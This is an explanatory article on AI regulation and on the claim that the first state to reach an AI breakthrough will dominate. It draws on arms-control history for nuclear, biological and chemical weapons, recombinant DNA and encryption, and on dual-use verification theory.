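# Is AI harder to regulate than earlier technologies, and does the first to a breakthrough dominate?

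## The two claims and where they come from

AI regulation is the effort by governments to set binding rules for how companies, armed forces and individuals build and use artificial intelligence. Governments have regulated dangerous technologies before, including nuclear energy, medicines and aircraft, with mixed results. Two claims often come up when people ask whether governments can do the same for AI.

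The first claim is that AI is harder to regulate than earlier dangerous technologies because it spreads easily, has both civil and military uses, and attracts rival states. The second is that whoever reaches a decisive breakthrough first will dominate everyone else, so no state can risk restraint.

The dominance claim combines a prediction that the first to a breakthrough will dominate with advice not to hold back. Besides the prediction, the advice depends on two assumptions, that rivals would continue if one side stopped and that the winner could control what it had built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by views on control. People who expect the winner to rule and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

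The two claims reinforce each other. A government that believes the first to a breakthrough will dominate sees every month of mandatory testing as a month lost to its rival, so it refuses to require testing. The rival sees this refusal and draws the same conclusion about its own rules. Regulation becomes harder for both, and each can cite the other as proof that restraint would have been one-sided. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this policy, that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance, and thinks it is badly mistaken.

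The claims also conflict, because a technology that spreads too fast for regulators also spreads to the leader's rivals and reduces its lead. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that a leader who speeds up often helps competitors catch up because knowledge leaks.

### The technology and its terms

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities mostly from training and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. In training, the developer runs the program on a vast amount of text, images or other data. The program predicts, for example, the next word of a passage, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The cycle repeats an enormous number of times, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Compute is the computing work of training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point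 operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

An AI model's weights are stored in a file. Producing them may take a data centre full of specialised chips, but copying them takes only storage and a connection, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the early literature, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) anticipated that even very expensive systems could spread quickly once they existed, because copies would be cheap. Much of the argument about regulation depends on whether one focuses on the high cost of making a model or the low cost of copying it.

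A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model may lose the label within a year as more capable ones are released, even if it hasn't changed.

Two further terms describe systems that people expect or fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American officials may mean something much more modest by it.) Neither term is precisely defined. Goertzel and Pitt, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, found no clear division between AGI and narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and reported that attempts to set criteria had failed. They expected this vagueness and the obvious economic benefits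 to keep governments from regulating AGI based on speculative risks.

### Three aims of regulation

People who disagree about whether governments can regulate AI often have different jobs in mind.

The easiest regulatory job is making products safe. A government may want a medical chatbot to give sound advice, or a hiring program to treat applicants fairly. The seller has an address and assets and wants access to the market, so the government can fine it or shut it out without another state's permission. Even rival states can agree on a loose general approach to product safety. All the G20 states, including China and Russia, accepted the non-binding Carolina Principles in August 2026, according to Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), a partisan American commentary that welcomes the agreement. The principles favour existing laws for each sector over new AI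 regulators, and reserve new rules for demonstrated, novel harms.

Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and small groups is harder. A model might help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a pathogen. A government can pressure the developers it knows, but a single developer anywhere can undo the caution of all the others by publishing the weights of a capable model. But even governments that agree on little else share an interest in keeping these abilities from terrorists.

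The hardest aim is to limit what powerful states and companies develop. No higher authority can enforce such limits on a great power, which may also regard its leading companies as part of its strength. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises a range of possible international agreements that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, set out in September 2026. The narrowest would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI. Under more ambitious ones, states would test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei thought an agreement to slow AI development as a whole would be much harder to reach, because the incentive to defect could be enormous. He thought any deal would need either strong verification (a reliable way of checking that the parties keep it) or terms so limited that cheating would bring no existential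 military advantage.

These differences matter for weighing evidence. If a government forces a faulty chatbot off the market, we learn almost nothing about whether two armies can agree to stop at some level of capability. The dominance claim bears mainly on efforts to limit states and companies, since hardly anyone expects to gain dominance by selling products like unsafe hiring software.

### The claims before 2015

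Both claims are older than the AI systems people now apply them to. In 2000 Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant abandoning technologies that could lead to machines beyond human control. McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, replied in *Accelerating AI* that relinquishment could not work in a world of competing sovereign states. His short essay already contains most of the reasoning that officials use today.

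McGinnis argued that states are unlikely to give up AI research on their own, because computing power is central to military strength. If the United States did so, rogue nations would have even more incentive to develop the technology. A worldwide agreement would have to be verified, and he thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, citing Iran and North Korea. He thought AI would be much harder, because building a bomb involves relatively few technologies and needs substantial infrastructure, while there are many routes to human-level AI and a researcher could work on it in a garage. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the inventions would be so lucrative. He concluded that regulating AI research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth". He wanted the US government to fund research into "friendly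 AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people, through peer-reviewed grants like those that support medical research. If the friendly systems kept a head start, they could help guard against the others.

The idea that AI can be developed out of sight in a garage has held up poorly. Frontier training in 2026 takes data centres, and officials can count computing capacity by country. Kumari cites a White House report, via *Fortune*, that puts 74 per cent of the world's compute in the United States. Officials can learn little from such a count, however, about who can run a model after someone has copied it. The step about military value has held up better, and it doesn't depend on whether AI can be developed in a garage.

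McGinnis's argument also requires little. It requires that AI confer some military advantage and that no one can check whether rivals have stopped developing it, but not that the first developer would dominate the world. His essay also assumes that the United States is on the whole the best guardian of a peaceful world. A strategist in Beijing could reject that premise, put China in the place of the United States, and reach the same advice by the same steps. If both governments followed that advice, they would be in a race.

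Other writers of the period stated the dominance claim more strongly. Shulman (2011) wrote that a lead in AI might translate into overwhelming military advantage, and that the resulting arms race could work against any choice to slow down and manage the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar argument from several authors, including McGinnis: AGI could give the first country to develop it an immense economic and military advantage, so limits on research might even spur other countries to go faster. The economist James Miller went furthest, suggesting that a state losing the race might think the prize worth a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation killed most of its own population. He applied the same reasoning to companies, with each developer taking a risk on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise take it first.

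The survey also lists proposed responses. Some people wanted review boards for AGI research, like those that vet medical experiments at universities. The jurist Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research projects posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan, from a writer named Wilson, was a treaty under which experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If they agreed it had, states would have to regulate the research or suspend it temporarily.

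Sotala and Yampolskiy had doubts about all of this, mainly because the non-cooperation of even a single nation might lead to catastrophe, and states had found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. But they did not fully accept the argument that regulation was futile. They responded to McGinnis and Miller, who both held that a state could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons, that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They also relayed Shulman's idea that an AI system could act as a treaty inspector with unlimited access to a state's secrets, if its builders restricted it to reporting only violations. They concluded that many technologies had come under international regulation despite the difficulties, that an AGI arms race was among the worst possible scenarios, and that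 regulation deserved support even though its best form remained unclear.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, likewise favoured cooperation. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, and that hostility between them would encourage risk-taking and errors of judgment. But he hesitated to publicise the point too openly, in case talk of an arms race sped one up.

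### From the seminar to the head of state

The talk spread anyway. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, made the dominance claim without the reasoning behind it, saying that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world".

Nine years later, the American president made the link to regulation explicit. On 12 September 2026, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He also said that "we can put guardrails", but did not name any. On 14 September, he wrote on his social network that the only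 guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Trump had used nearly the same phrase weeks earlier in an interview about data centres and energy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls AI 'Bigger Than Oil' In the Race Against China*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, shared the worry. He wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

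The slogan leaves open what the winner gains. Townhall's explanation ranges from military dominance and global power to becoming the world's hub for medical research, trade and investment. A country might well become the best place in the world to do AI research without gaining power over other countries, and only that power would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent a rival's victory.

Opinion on what to do falls roughly into three camps. The first wants to win the race. It holds that the leading state must stay ahead, and sees any rule that slows that state down as a danger. The second thinks the race is the greater danger, and wants rival powers to agree to limit AI and slow down together. The third treats AI as an ordinary technology, and expects it to spread slowly through the economy and change a great deal of work without giving anyone control of the world. Amadori and colleagues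 describe a broader view related to the third, the "replacement doctrine". Some of its adherents expect machines to take over nearly all human labour, but do not foresee a weapon that would let one actor prevail over all others.

Many people belong to more than one camp. Amodei wants AI companies to pace themselves, and he also wants the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which he believes could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He thinks the two fit together because the size of that lead limits how much American companies can slow down without falling behind.

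## What made earlier technologies easier or harder to control

Governments have had very mixed results in controlling earlier technologies. Almost every state that promised not to build nuclear weapons has kept its promise, while the United States tried for about two decades to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and then gave up.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, attributes much of the difference to whether states want restraint and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against the needless suffering and harm to civilians it would cause and the danger that it would set off an arms race or a war. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many of them have to join. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI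 Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study that also covers civilian technologies, adds that governments find physical things far easier to control than knowledge or software.

These findings suggest that six properties make a technology easier to control. If it needs a scarce physical input, inspectors can count and trace that input. If it needs large or distinctive facilities, satellites and spies can find them. If few actors can build it, fewer governments have to agree. A clear line between permitted and forbidden use lets everyone recognize cheating. States give up a weapon more readily if it has little military value, and commercial value matters in the same way for civilian technologies. People are also more willing to accept the burdens of control once they have seen the technology cause harm.

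These factors matter most between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), each party to an arms agreement complies mainly because the others do. The agreement weakens if nobody can tell who is cheating, or if so many actors can get the technology that one defector would tempt the rest to defect too.

### Nuclear weapons

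A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining either is the hardest step in making one. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Both materials are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. But they also have civilian uses. Nuclear power stations usually run on slightly enriched uranium, and an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that enrich it to produce weapons-grade uranium. Reactors also produce plutonium as a by-product, which a reprocessing plant can separate for bombs.

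In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a ban policed only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security". Much of the work was the same for civil and military purposes, so a country could openly do most of what a bomb required. A single diffusion plant, a type of enrichment factory, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank, dreary work that well-qualified people would not want. The inspectors would also fall behind the science, and would struggle to find a factory that used a process they did not know about.

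The consultants were hopeful all the same, because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction and they did not expect further discoveries to change that. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous materials and plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a danger signal, whatever its stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the six months that followed as a debate in name only. The Americans, who feared Soviet troops in Europe, would not give up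 the bomb without controls, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto or its own bomb project. The Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider there to have been more than enough causes for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Uranium was as scarce in 1946 as it was two decades later, so a physical basis for control already existed, but the two countries lacked a political basis for it.

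The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded leaders to try again with a more modest goal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that already had the bomb could keep it, and every other member promised never to make one. Members without the bomb may run nuclear power stations, but they must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations, mostly by simple methods. They count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install seals and cameras that would show whether anyone had opened a store between visits.

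Even a false declaration is useful to inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency noted the contradiction in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

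The original system was weak because it mainly covered sites that states had declared. Inspectors repeatedly missed secret sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite the inspections. Governments responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit nearly any location and wipe surfaces to test for nuclear particles. Baker found no known major failure under this stronger system, though it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. He also found that every secret programme the older system missed either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. That record is better than McGinnis suggested when he cited Iran and North Korea as proof that nobody could verify a nuclear ban.

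Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, although dozens could. Five held their first tests within twenty years: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Only five more states have built the bomb in the six decades since. India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, which outside experts usually date to the late 1960s, and South Africa built a handful of bombs and later dismantled them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

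The states that already had the bomb accepted much less. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and bombers, and at first checked on each other by satellite. Later they let in inspectors, and at three missile assembly sites about 30 monitors lived nearby and examined what came out of the gates. Both sides mostly complied while the treaties lasted, but *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes how several collapsed as relations worsened. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limits long-range weapons.

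### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The rule is simple and covers the whole class of weapon. But no global agency carries out inspections or enforces the ban, as Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Much of the work took place in a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Western governments had suspected the truth for years but could not demand an inspection. Even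 with full access, inspectors would have struggled, because germs give off no radiation, grow from a tiny sample, and can be produced with much the same equipment as vaccines.

Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons as a success, and it has been one if judged by whether armies use them. But it is a poor precedent for controls that depend on knowing what a rival is developing. It also didn't demand much sacrifice from the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and still had its nuclear arsenal. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

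Efforts to control poison gas began badly. An 1899 declaration banned only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and Germany tried it hoping to break the deadlock at the front. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if another country broke it.

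The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. They must also open parts of their civilian chemical industry to inspectors, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. In 2023 the inspecting organisation confirmed that the last declared stockpile, held by the United States, had been destroyed. Undeclared weapons can remain, however, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Even so, few arms treaties have gone this far. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only one other major agreement since the Second World War that required verification, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have abandoned.

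States have banned poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre argue that this is because armies found they could do without gas, while nuclear weapons give their owners unique political power. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable.

### Genetic engineering and encryption

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments and asked everyone else to do the same, and university and industry laboratories complied. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, including five scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should resume under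 specific restrictions, which were included in American guidelines the same year.

Vermeer thinks the pause worked because the community was small and shared an understanding of the risks, and because the question was limited to technical safety. The researchers also gave up little, since they expected to go back to work. The restraint did not extend to armies. The Soviet weapons programme took up genetic engineering in the same decade, regardless of what Soviet scientists had agreed to in California.

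Self-restraint among scientists worked less well once the field had grown. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations and despite years of public warnings from other scientists. Some colleagues knew about the work and did not stop it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government business. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that the method would spread abroad and make its work harder. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. It also told an engineering society that a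 symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules, which led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency tried talking openly with academics, and for a while the two sides agreed on a limited review of research for national security.

The government then treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could export strong ones only if they included "key escrow", a spare key that officials could ask to use. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption, and the agreement with the private sector broke down. In 1996 the US National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Legislation and court cases about free speech weakened the controls further, and within a few years the government had removed most of them.

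Vermeer judges that the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who most worried the security agencies got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Products with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption also left security holes, including some that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public-safety organisations. The rule was fairly clear, since it depended largely on the strength of the encryption, but that did not help much because encryption is mathematics and much of the economy wanted it. Vermeer concludes that AI policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

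### What Lamberth and Scharre conclude

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed a century and a half of arms control and found that whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference to whether states kept it. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, but they have kept informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports. States usually held back because they feared an opponent would respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

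Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint. The American-Soviet treaties were complicated but easier to maintain, because they applied in peacetime and needed the consent of only two governments.

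Governments have often misjudged the new technologies they were regulating. A 1907 convention protected "undefended" cities from aerial bombing, but its drafters didn't foresee how poorly air defences would protect any city. Acting early can still help, because a weapon may be easier to ban before any army relies on it. States banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, and the ban has held.

Lamberth and Scharre think AI will be difficult to control because it is new, it has uses everywhere, and nobody can see from the outside what software a weapon is running. A state could also change the software as soon as inspectors left. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". They think limits on particular uses are more promising. For example, governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent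 or not, since inspectors can check a drone's size and weapons more easily than its code. They also see specialised chips as a possible point of control.

Their advice includes patience, since the leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 and achieved fairly modest results. Most of their evidence is about what armies build and do, so it applies mainly to limits between rival states.

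### The problem of hindsight

It is easy to pick out the properties that mattered in hindsight. For instance, the limited military value of gas is a good explanation of why states gave it up, but nobody could have measured that value in 1914.

Nuclear control looked much less promising at the start than it does now. The 1946 consultants thought that inspectors could not provide security if countries kept their own enrichment plants. Yet the system that later limited the number of nuclear states relies on inspectors even though countries keep their own plants. In the 1960s President Kennedy, quoted by Vermeer, predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than half a century later, the total has reached ten, including South Africa.

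Some of what made nuclear control work did not exist in 1946. There were no spy satellites, and inspectors did not yet swab walls for particles. The line between peaceful and military use was also less clear, and Barnard and colleagues thought the two activities were nearly identical. Klyman and Piliero describe the line as sharp, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. They think AI has no equivalent. The physics had not changed between the two accounts, but governments had negotiated where the line should run. The United States, for example, has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI may look hard to control today partly because nobody has yet done comparable work.

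This offers only limited comfort. The consultants had already identified uranium as the point of control, and it remained so. The great powers have never given up their own bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by asking only states without a bomb to abstain, and by then five had one. Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong partly because fears like his pushed governments to act. The history also happened only once. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so we may learn more from how people reasoned at the time than from the result.

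### AI on the same scale

Vermeer scores nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering on four properties, including barriers to entry and whether there are physical assets to control. The table below applies the six properties from the start of this section. "Yes" means the technology has the property, which makes it easier to control. The scores are rough judgements.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Strong cryptography | AI |
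|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Few capable actors | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Clear line between permitted and forbidden use | Partly, and clearer over time | Clear for weapons, unclear for research | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by strength | No for general models, possible for some uses |
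| Little value forgone | No | Yes, for states with nuclear weapons | Mostly | Yes | No, because commerce needed it | Probably not |
| Visible harm | Yes | Some | Yes | No, only feared | No | Disputed |
| Result | Few new nuclear states, but arsenals remain | Little use, but a vast secret breach | Declared stocks gone, some use | Pause observed, then rules | Controls abandoned | Open |

Disputes over AI's physical inputs and capable actors arise largely because making a model is different from copying one. Klyman and Piliero accept that training an advanced model takes chips that few countries can make, which gives chips a role like that of enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. But they stress that private companies lead the field, with 51 notable models in 2023 compared with two from governments, and that anyone can download many models only a generation behind the best.

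Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little value once a state can be sure of retaliating, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Lamberth and Scharre are more cautious, and suspect that some of the talk about military AI is not matched by what armed forces are investing. On harm, Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. People disagree about how much lesser harms should count and whether governments will act without a disaster.

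Klyman and Piliero conclude that copying the nuclear approach will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. Baker is more optimistic, and thinks that with enough preparation, verifying large-scale training could become no harder than the verification problems states managed with nuclear weapons. These conclusions are compatible because Baker considers whether inspectors could monitor the chips that train a model, while Klyman and Piliero worry mostly about what happens once copies of the model are circulating.

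## Dual use: when the useful and the dangerous are the same system

A technology is dual use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both harmless and harmful ones. AI qualifies, since similar software can plan a supermarket's deliveries or coordinate a swarm of armed drones. People who think AI is unusually hard to regulate often give this as a main reason.

Dual use alone is a weak reason to think AI is harder to regulate, because nearly every technology is dual use. Lorries carry food and soldiers, and both miners and armies use explosives. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civil use, including rockets, aircraft and ships. So we need to know why dual use has caused some agreements to fail but not others.

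### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales. One, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using the technology for military or civil purposes. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civil version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones.

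Integration is how widely armed forces and the civil economy use a technology. Aircraft score high. Nuclear technology scores low despite its power, because it has few uses besides electricity and bombs, and states mostly keep it at separate sites.

Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so the parties need closer inspections. High integration makes those inspections more dangerous for the host, because they expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking a civil drone factory for armed drones may also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and how a commercial power system is designed. If a technology has both problems, any inspection close enough to catch cheating is likely to reveal more than the host will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

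They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely do people use it? | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Agreements, at first without inspectors |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | Mixed, but some agreements with intrusive inspections |
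| Yes | Widely | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| No | Widely | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites, modern biotechnology, motor vehicles | Almost no agreements, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspections |

The most persuasive cases are rockets and satellites, because the technologies changed category while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding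 inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors, because American officials were confident they could recognise a bomb in orbit. But later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by then both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The two governments agreed to detailed inspections of their missiles in 1987, so hostility between them can't be the whole explanation for the failed talks.

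These histories support the theory better than the overall count does. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe scored each case themselves, knowing how it had turned out. They say politics matters as well as technology, but they don't try to measure how much.

### Why they put AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone in 2023 and developed the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They think an army could convert a civilian AI system to military use in hours, where older technologies took months, because AI relies mainly on software and data. AI could also remove the physical clues that identify other weapons. A warship without a crew needs no cabins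 or life support, so a navy could fit missiles to an ordinary-looking cargo ship.

To find out what a model is for, inspectors would probably have to examine its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Few governments would show a rival all this. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors examining a general-purpose model might learn about everything the host uses it for, whereas those at a nuclear power station learn very little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think AGI could arrive by the early to mid-2030s and expect it to pose the same difficulty, since a system able to do almost any mental work could run an economy's supply chains or plan a war.

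The conclusion about AI goes beyond the cases they tested. Their 2023 data covered weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, partly because states have little to gain from jointly limiting them. Yet in 2025 they described AI as this kind of technology and compared it to electricity. If they are right, most governments' lack of interest may explain the absence of AI treaties more simply than the difficulty of inspection does.

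Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would put digital watermarks in their military systems, run them on separate hardware or networks, and build them so that people can follow their reasoning. They would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to avoid such exclusion, which could have cost them $600 million a year.

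However, a watermark identifies only the systems a state chooses to mark. A state that wanted to cheat would leave it out, and finding the unmarked system would require the same intrusive inspections that made AI hard to control. Vaynman and Volpe also state that the cartel can work only if being first to AGI would not let one state eliminate its adversaries, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too great. The plan therefore can't reassure a government that believes the dominance claim.

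### Uranium, software flaws and data centres

Uranium enrichment can be controlled even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but inspectors can easily measure the level of enrichment by taking samples. Most reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a modern bomb typically uses about 90 per cent.

Inspections also pose little risk to the host outside its nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned only nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

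There is nothing comparable to measure in a model that finds software flaws. To repair a flaw, a security team first confirms that it is real, often by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The team then writes a patch and runs the exploit again to check that the patch blocks it. An attacker takes the same steps, except for those involving the patch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes AI agents that do most of the security team's work for OpenAI's customers.

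In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for cybersecurity. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws so that the software's owners could fix them. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service could have used the same exploits to break into computers.

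Flaw-finding models are also deeply integrated into civilian and military life. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and a Ukrainian ministry among the users of its security models. A Russian inspector checking whether anyone was using these models for attacks would have to see how NATO protects its networks, so the models fall in the dead zone.

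A data centre is easier to notice but almost as hard to interpret. An outside observer can see the building's size and power supply, but not whether the chips are training a chatbot or a system that plans military operations. Access to the building may not settle the question either, because there may be no military purpose to find during training. A developer can train a general-purpose model on a broad mixture of data, and an army can adapt it months later.

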